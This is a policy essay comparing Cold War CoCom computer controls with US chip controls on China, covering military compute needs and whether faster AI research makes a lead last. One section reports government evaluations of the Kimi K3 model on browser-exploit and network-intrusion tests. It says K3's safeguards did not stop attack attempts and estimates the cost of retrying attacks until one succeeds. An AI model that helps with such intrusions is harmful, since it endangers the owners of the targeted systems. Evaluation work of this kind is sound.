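RAND's *Selling the Russians the Rope?* usefully proposes judging technology imports by whether the buyer can absorb the technology, spread it beyond one or two showcase sites and build on it. The Soviet Union partly succeeded in absorbing it but did badly at spreading it and building on it.

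### Controls, planning and other causes

Historians disagree about how much of the lag CoCom caused. Leese's *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (2023) treats the embargo as part of a successful strategy to put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage. Cappiello thinks the controls and the Soviet response to them together widened the gap far more than anyone expected. Goodman puts more weight on the Soviet Union's own choice to keep a "distant relationship" with the international computer industry, which meant giving up many of the benefits. Wellman's *A Chip in the Curtain* considers the use of computers in Soviet society a bigger problem than their development.

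Goodman's account fits the early lag best. Knowledge of the transistor spread quickly through the West in the 1950s, and Soviet specialists read the Western literature. Goodman argues that the Soviet military could have had transistor computers better than the M-220 before 1964 if it had pressed for them. It didn't make them a priority. Soviet engineers also preferred analog machines, which represent numbers as voltages or currents and were easier to build. These suited many engineering calculations but were of little use for record-keeping, which became the largest market for computers in the West.

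Central planning made this mistake harder to correct. IBM's business customers demanded better printers, larger memories and easier programming, and its engineers responded. Soviet factories faced no comparable pressure from customers. Time reported in the 1970s that the Soviet State Bank, the world's largest bank, still had no modern computer system for processing cheques or keeping accounts. An embargo can't explain why domestic factories didn't offer better service or why managers saw so little use for the computers they had.

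East Germany's record suggests that CoCom's controls left room for better engineering than the Soviet Union achieved. East Germany was also under the controls and had a planned economy, but its ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system and programs without trouble. Hungarian specialists couldn't get an IBM program to run on the Soviet-designed ES-1020. East German engineers had more contact with the West and long experience of high-quality manufacturing.

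Of the causes of the Soviet lag, controls probably had the most influence on weak components. In 1980, the CIA estimated that the Soviets were five to seven years behind the United States in two important steps of chip manufacturing. The largest early ES model, the ES-1050, used chips that ran extremely hot, and some of these computers barely worked for long periods after installation. The smaller ES-1020 and ES-1022 reportedly had problems with fires. Freer access to Western chipmaking equipment and the people who ran it would probably have helped, though Soviet factories might still have used the equipment badly.

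The controls also kept the fastest machines out. Control Data estimated in 1977 that the Soviet Union needed 25 large computers a year, worth $75 million to $100 million. The Soviet Union had spent $1.3 billion on Western technology for its Kama truck factory alone, so it could probably have afforded them. Twenty-five machines as fast as the IBM 370/158 that the US approved for that factory would have added nearly seven times as much computing power a year as BESM-6 production did. That would have helped Soviet scientists a lot, even if it did nothing for Soviet computer design.

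Weak local manufacturers hurt computer users much less in Western Europe than in the Soviet Union. Goodman notes that most Western European manufacturers also struggled to compete with American companies, even with government support. But a French or West German business could buy from IBM, while a Soviet user often had to accept the domestic machine.

The first six or seven years of the Soviet lag therefore look mostly self-inflicted. CoCom probably contributed more to the lag in supercomputers and, from the 1970s, in chips. Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom "for all intents and purposes" worked, although they also call its results mixed. The Soviet Union did remain behind, but it probably would have done so under a looser embargo too.

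### China is a different kind of rival

China's position differs from that of the Soviet Union on almost every point that explains the Soviet lag.

| | Soviet Union in the 1970s | China in 2026 | Likely effect on China's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| World markets | Sold few computers, even within the Eastern bloc | Exports widely and supplies minerals that others need | Shorter |
| Research and people | Read Western journals, but few specialists could travel | Publishes heavily and recruits experts abroad | Shorter |
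| Companies | Ministries and state factories | Dozens of competing AI developers | Shorter |
| Capital | State budgets and scarce foreign currency | Private investors as well as the state | Shorter |
| Allied controls | CoCom, with regular meetings and vetoes | Separate agreements and national rules | Shorter |
| Chipmaking tools | Weak domestic industry under embargo | Can't buy the most advanced lithography machines | Longer |

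Leese finds Chinese industrial espionage "eerily like" the Soviet kind. The resemblance holds for acquisition, but China uses what it acquires much better, as DeepSeek showed with the H800. Chinese companies pass the test in *Selling the Russians the Rope?* because they have absorbed American hardware and published methods, spread them among many developers and added methods of their own.

The few months by which Chinese models trail can't be compared directly with the Soviet Union's seven years, because AI advances much faster than computers did then. Control Data took about six years to get from the 3600, which matched the BESM-6, to the 7600 (later renamed the Cyber 76), which was rated at 56 times the BESM-6. With training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, the same 56-fold gap would be a lag of only a year and a half by the formula used earlier. A short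 lag today can therefore mean a large difference in hardware.

Copying also takes less time when the product is software. Soviet engineers who had the plans of an IBM computer still needed factories that could make its parts. A Chinese developer can distil an American model by training on its answers, without reproducing the chips that generated them, so waiting and copying can leave it only months behind.

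China has some of the same trouble allocating scarce computers that the Soviet Union had. Galeev and Sastry point to Chinese companies and local governments that stockpiled chips inefficiently, and China also divides its compute among many developers. But Beijing is trying to coordinate its provinces better, and a Chinese company that wastes its chips risks losing customers to a rival, a risk Soviet ministries didn't face.

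CoCom's members were never fully united. Britain, France and Japan pressed for exceptions even while they depended on the US for their defence. Today China is a much bigger customer than the Soviet Union was, and it can retaliate by withholding rare earths. Washington must also build a coalition after the competition has begun, which is harder. Cain's account suggests that it may have to let allies sell some less advanced equipment to keep them from selling the best. CoCom restricted even typewriters in its early years. The Hoover Institution draws a related lesson, that short, up-to-date lists shared by several countries are easier to enforce.

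The safeguards of the 1970s are relevant to rented chips because a government that wants to allow civilian but not military work again needs to know what a customer is computing. The argument over 100-millisecond jobs shows how easily officials can disagree about what counts as adequate supervision. But the US is in a stronger position with a data centre abroad than it was with a computer in Moscow, because the chips stay with their owner, who can cut off a customer at once instead of waiting for spare parts to run out.

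TechCentral warns against simple parallels with the Cold War, when Western pressure over an oil pipeline caused only a short delay and persuaded Moscow to make its own steel pipes. But advanced chips are much harder to replace than pipes. The Soviet Union could copy an integrated circuit's design years before it could manufacture the circuit reliably. Huawei faces a similar problem in making enough good processors and memory with older tools.

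The Soviet comparison is therefore most useful for China's chip industry. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. That gap is closer to the Soviet lag in components than to the lag of Chinese AI models, which trail American ones by only a few months. Chinese AI developers have partly escaped the chip lag by using imported, smuggled and rented chips, whereas Soviet factories could not rent time on computers in the United States.

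## Which military and strategic capabilities depend on scarce computing power?

CoCom's officials kept the fastest computers from the Soviet Union partly because they thought advanced weapons depended on them. Many weapons needed much less computing power than assumed, and the same is true of many military uses of AI. A drone can recognise a target with a small model on a modest chip. Advanced hacking, close surveillance of a whole country and AI research need much more computing power, so a chip shortage affects them more.

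### A limit between two bounds

After the Cold War, American officials had to decide which computers Russia and China could buy freely. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) gave them a method based on three conditions, all of which must hold for an export limit to achieve anything. Some problem of great importance to national security must require a powerful computer. A hostile country must have the scientists and the military industry to use the answer. And governments must be able to control who gets the computer.

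A useful limit therefore lies between two bounds. The lower bound is the most powerful computer the rival can get anyway, by building it or buying it through dealers nobody can monitor. The upper bound is the least powerful computer that can do the important job. Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). If the job needs a computer rated at 7,000 Mtops and the rival can already get one rated at 5,000 at most, a limit between those figures blocks the job. If the rival can already get one rated at 8,000, no limit will block the job.

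To find the upper bound, the researchers asked engineers for the least powerful computer that could do their work. Engineers were not used to this question because they nearly always want a faster machine, and some of their answers were subjective. The minimum for a given job tends to fall as algorithms improve, while the lower bound rises with each generation of ordinary computers. The controls therefore tend to stop restricting any particular job eventually, though new and more demanding jobs may replace it.

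In mid-1995 the study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops and expected it to pass 16,000 Mtops before the end of the decade. It found that one group of weapons research jobs needed about 7,000 Mtops and one group of battlefield jobs needed about 10,000. A limit of 7,000 Mtops would have protected both groups, but only until about the end of 1996.

### How ordinary processors raised the lower bound

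The lower bound rose quickly because ordinary computers became easy to enlarge. In 1994 the American company Silicon Graphics sold a machine with two processors for $128,000 and a version with 18 for $1.2 million. A buyer could order the two-processor machine, which was below the export limit, and add processors later without the company's help. Manufacturers sold thousands of such machines through dealers. Goodman and colleagues judged that governments could no longer control a model about two years after it went on sale.

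Buyers could also connect separate computers into a cluster, but in 1995 clusters worked badly for many military problems because the links were slow. In one test, a cluster of 16 workstations took four times as long to run a weather model as a single Cray supercomputer processor, although the workstations had a higher combined rating. Adding machines beyond the eighth helped little. The study therefore didn't use clusters to set the lower bound, but it warned that they were improving.

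By 2000, people had built computer clusters that exceeded the export limit. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes clusters rated at up to 70,000 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second) built from parts that anyone could buy. Connecting the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost.

| Year | American limit for Russia and China, in Mtops | What a buyer could get anyway, in Mtops |
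|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1,500 | 4,200 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | 4,800 |
| 2000 | 28,000 | Up to 70,000, as a cluster |

Only the 1996 limit for civilian buyers was above the lower bound. Eight years later, an ordinary new desktop computer was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006).

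GAO at first doubted that the lower bound was so high. Its *Export Controls* (1998) found that American companies dominated sales of powerful computers abroad and that Russia, China and India could build only small numbers of weaker ones. In a companion report, GAO criticised the 1995 study for lacking evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. That was a reasonable objection, since a machine that only Americans make isn't beyond control just because many people own one. But the Bureau of Export Administration, which wrote the export rules at the time, confirmed in 1998 that computers above 2,000 Mtops had become widely available by 1997, as the study had predicted. Two years later, GAO itself called the controls ineffective.

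Clusters could not replace every powerful computer. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. They could not split some problems between machines. Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer concluded in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) that controls were still viable but much weaker. They found many military uses for powerful computers, but few that were at once extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country and impossible without a machine that governments could still control.

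### Why modest machines designed advanced weapons

The designers of the first nuclear weapons used mechanical calculators. By 1995 a personal computer was enough for a basic design, and a workstation rated at 1,400 Mtops could run a fairly robust simulation of an explosion. More advanced designs needed both faster computers and measurements from real explosions, and Goodman and colleagues considered the measurements more important.

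The same computer can therefore be more useful to one country than to another. An Energy Department study, summarised by GAO, found that powerful computers would help China's nuclear programme most, particularly under a ban on testing. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines rated at 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops after their tests of May 1998, because the tests gave them data to work with. Russia had less to gain because it had already done many tests.

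Aircraft designers also used less computing power than one might expect. The figures in this table come from the 1995 study.

| Job | Computer used, in Mtops | Least that would do, in Mtops |
|---|---|---|
| F-117A stealth aircraft | 189 | About 0.8 |
| F-22 fighter | 958 | Probably 189 |
| One team's design for a later strike aircraft | 4,864 | About 3,485 |
| Detecting fast missiles from a ship | 8,980, for development | About 7,400 |
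| Military weather forecasts | 10,625 | About the same |
| Modelling water flow to make submarines quieter | 21,125 | About the same |

(The study's first figure can't be right, because IBM introduced the computer it names in 1985, after the F-117A had entered service. The estimate of 0.8 is for a machine that did exist when Lockheed designed the aircraft.)

Modest computers were enough for the F-117A partly because other parts of the project were harder. A country trying to copy the aircraft would have had more trouble with its advanced materials than with computing. Design teams can also wait longer for a computer's results. Some bought faster computers mainly to keep expensive staff and facilities from sitting idle, a concern that matters less to a government that can tolerate a slower project.

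If a computing job is long enough, a slower computer makes it impractical. One submarine design programme needed at least 2,000 runs of 10 to 20 hours each on a Cray, or two to five years on one machine. On a computer a tenth as fast, the work would have taken 23 to 46 years. The engineers could not easily divide the calculation among many processors, so a limit on single fast machines would have kept a rival from doing this work.

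Battlefield computing tasks tolerate even less delay. About two-thirds of the weapons research tasks in the study could run on computers whose spread could not be controlled, but nearly all the battlefield tasks it examined needed at least 7,000 Mtops. A ship has seconds to detect an incoming missile, and an aircraft has little space or power for a computer cluster.

Even so, better software could sometimes replace faster hardware. The American military's communications network for the 1991 Gulf War ran mostly on workstations rated at about 20 to 50 Mtops, and it was inadequate in late 1990. By the ground attack in February it was working well, and the improvement came entirely from software.

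These machines are very slow by current standards. One H100 performs more than a thousand times as many operations per second as the submarine designers' Cray, even in the 64-bit arithmetic that such simulations use. Weapons designers now want to solve larger problems. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) explains that the country needs detailed simulations to judge significant changes in its stockpile. Many of these larger problems remain out of reach even for exascale computers, which perform 10¹⁸ operations a second.

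But China has exascale computers too. The National Academies found credible evidence that China was the first country to deploy them and that it did so for national security work. This weakens the case for using chip controls to slow China's design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, although newer chips could still let Chinese designers run more simulations or use less power.

### Military AI that needs few chips

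For AI, the lower bound includes the models a country can download as well as the chips it can get. Goodman and colleagues listed features that make a computer hard to control, such as being small, being in use in large numbers and needing little help from its maker. Open-weight models have all of these features to an extreme degree, because anyone can copy them for almost nothing.

Chinese military purchases suggest that many uses fall below this bound. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2020. The military was buying systems for intelligence analysis, maintenance, electronic warfare, and navigation and target recognition in uncrewed vehicles. In 2022 the center identified 97 AI chips in public military purchase records, nearly all of them American designs. Secret purchases must be larger, but smugglers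 bring hundreds of thousands of chips into China, so its army can easily get a few thousand.

Some of these systems, such as those for target recognition, need little hardware. Suppose a drone examines 30 pictures a second with a model that performs 100 billion operations on each, or 3 trillion operations a second. Even if the drone's chip reaches only a tenth of its peak speed, a peak of 30 trillion 8-bit operations a second is enough. Such a chip scores 240 on the scale used in American export controls, a twentieth of the 4,800 that has triggered a licence requirement since 2022.

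Training the model also takes little compute. One H100 can train it on a million pictures, shown a hundred times each, in about 21 hours. Good pictures of the right ships and vehicles, taken in bad weather and from the right angles, are harder to get than the chip, much as nuclear designers found test data harder to get than a computer.

Language models for office work also need few chips. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a Meta model with 13 billion parameters to answer military questions. At two bytes per parameter, such a model needs 26 gigabytes, about a third of an H100's memory. Much military planning doesn't need a large model. American battle-management software in 1995 ran on workstations rated at 100 to 1,000 Mtops. A frontier model might produce better plans, but chip controls can't stop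 a general staff from using software to plan fuel deliveries or assign aircraft.

Mass surveillance can need far more computing power, depending on what the operator wants to know. Suppose a police force examines one picture a second from each of a million cameras, using H100s that run at 40% of their peak throughput.

| Method | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Small model that detects people and vehicles | 250 |
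| Model with 10 billion parameters that interprets each picture, using 500 tokens | 25,000 |
| Small model on every picture, with the larger one on the 1% it flags | 500 |

A chip shortage would prevent many police forces from using the second method, but the third might find most of what they are looking for with 2% of the chips. The shortage would hurt more if the police didn't know in advance what the small model should flag.

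### Kimi K3's results in hacking tests

Hacking depends more on frontier models, since weaker models fail at some steps altogether. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI ran only a few tests of how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could attack software and computer networks, and they called the results preliminary.

One test gave the models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The models had to turn each flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for intermediate steps. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier. K3 never achieved full control, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

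The other test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. It had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Best American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts |

One success in ten attempts is weak evidence of how often K3 would succeed, since a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45% could plausibly produce that result. The average step reached is better evidence of a gap because it uses all ten attempts.

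K3's single success still matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one. The institutes limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, which would cost at most $1,500 at K3's price for output. The 22 attempts would therefore cost no more than $33,000, and a state doesn't need many chips to run them. Real attackers would find it harder, though, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first few failures might alert the target.

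More attempts would help less with the browser flaws. Even if K3 had a small chance of success that didn't show up in 41 tasks, an attacker would need many more attempts than with an American model. The American advantage in this test is therefore more than speed, at least until China has a better model.

It is less clear that the chip shortage caused this gap, because American models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves Chinese developers less to copy. The institutes turned off the American models' safeguards for the test, which ordinary customers can't do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a better American model, even though the US government has access to stronger tools than China's.

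### Would faster AI research make a lead permanent?

AI research may be the most important use of scarce chips, because better AI could speed up everything else. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case for export controls in a January 2025 essay. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips. He thought that if China could get that many, it might take the lead even with equal models, by putting more of its talent and money into military uses than the US did. If it couldn't, only America and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. He argued that they might turn this temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

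Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed about both the military danger and the speed of change. He told CNN in July 2025 that China's military would not rely on American chips because Washington could cut them off, and that China already had plenty of computing power. He has also dismissed the idea that any company is close to an all-powerful AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI's effects to spread over decades because organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit.

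Huang's first point is hard to reconcile with the military purchase records, which listed almost only American designs. His second is stronger for uses that need few chips, but it doesn't address Amodei's concern about systems that need millions.

Even if AI speeds up research, a lead doesn't automatically grow. Suppose the leader needs 12 months for the next step in capability, then six, then three, because each new model helps build its successor. A rival that starts eight months behind stays eight months behind if it matches the leader's research speed at each level. If it has too few chips, each step might take it twice as long, and the gap would widen.

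| | Leader | Rival with equal research speed | Rival that needs twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | January 2027 | September 2027 (8 months) | September 2027 (8 months) |
| First step | January 2028 | September 2028 (8 months) | September 2029 (20 months) |
| Second step | July 2028 | March 2029 (8 months) | September 2030 (26 months) |
| Third step | October 2028 | June 2029 (8 months) | March 2031 (29 months) |

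The rival with equal research speed never falls further behind in time. In October 2028, however, it has completed only one step, while the leader has completed three. The slower rival has a real delay, but each step adds less to it because the steps get shorter. If the steps kept halving in length, the delay would never exceed 32 months.

A lasting lead therefore requires more than self-improving AI. The leader must also keep an advantage in chips, or use the period when its lead is largest to do something the rival can't undo, such as securing its own networks or building much better weapons.

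METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, probably because AI is helping with the research. This supports Amodei's premise more than Huang's because it is hard to reconcile with slow, steady progress at the frontier, but it doesn't show how much slower the research would be with a tenth of the chips. By July 2026, Chinese models had not clearly fallen further behind, even though the American frontier had sped up. So far, the evidence better fits the case of a rival with equal research speed, perhaps because Chinese companies could still rent chips and copy American models.

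### Being first and using AI widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters as much as Amodei thinks. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computers, by using it throughout the economy. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook its rivals by spreading machine tools and mechanical engineering through ordinary factories. In the 1980s Japan led in several branches of electronics, but American businesses made wider use of computers.

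Ding thinks that spreading a new technology takes decades and depends more on large numbers of competent engineers than on a few brilliant laboratories. Ding judges China to be much worse at this than at inventing new technology. With Allan Dafoe, Ding applied a similar argument to armed forces and found that electricity changed them broadly but slowly, partly by making the industry behind them more productive.

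If Ding is right, an eight-month lag in frontier models should have little effect on the balance of power. A factory that takes ten years to reorganise around AI would gain little by starting with this year's model rather than last year's. But Lennart Heim's argument about the number of AI workers implies that chip controls could still hurt China if its businesses had to ration AI, even if its best laboratory were only a few months behind.

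Hacking fits Ding's argument poorly, because a single team with a better model can do serious damage before anyone else has adopted it. AI agents might also speed up adoption. Factories had to train people to use machine tools, but an agent can rewrite a company's software or run part of its accounts without years of retraining. The number of agents a country can run would then matter more, and a shortage of chips would slow adoption directly.
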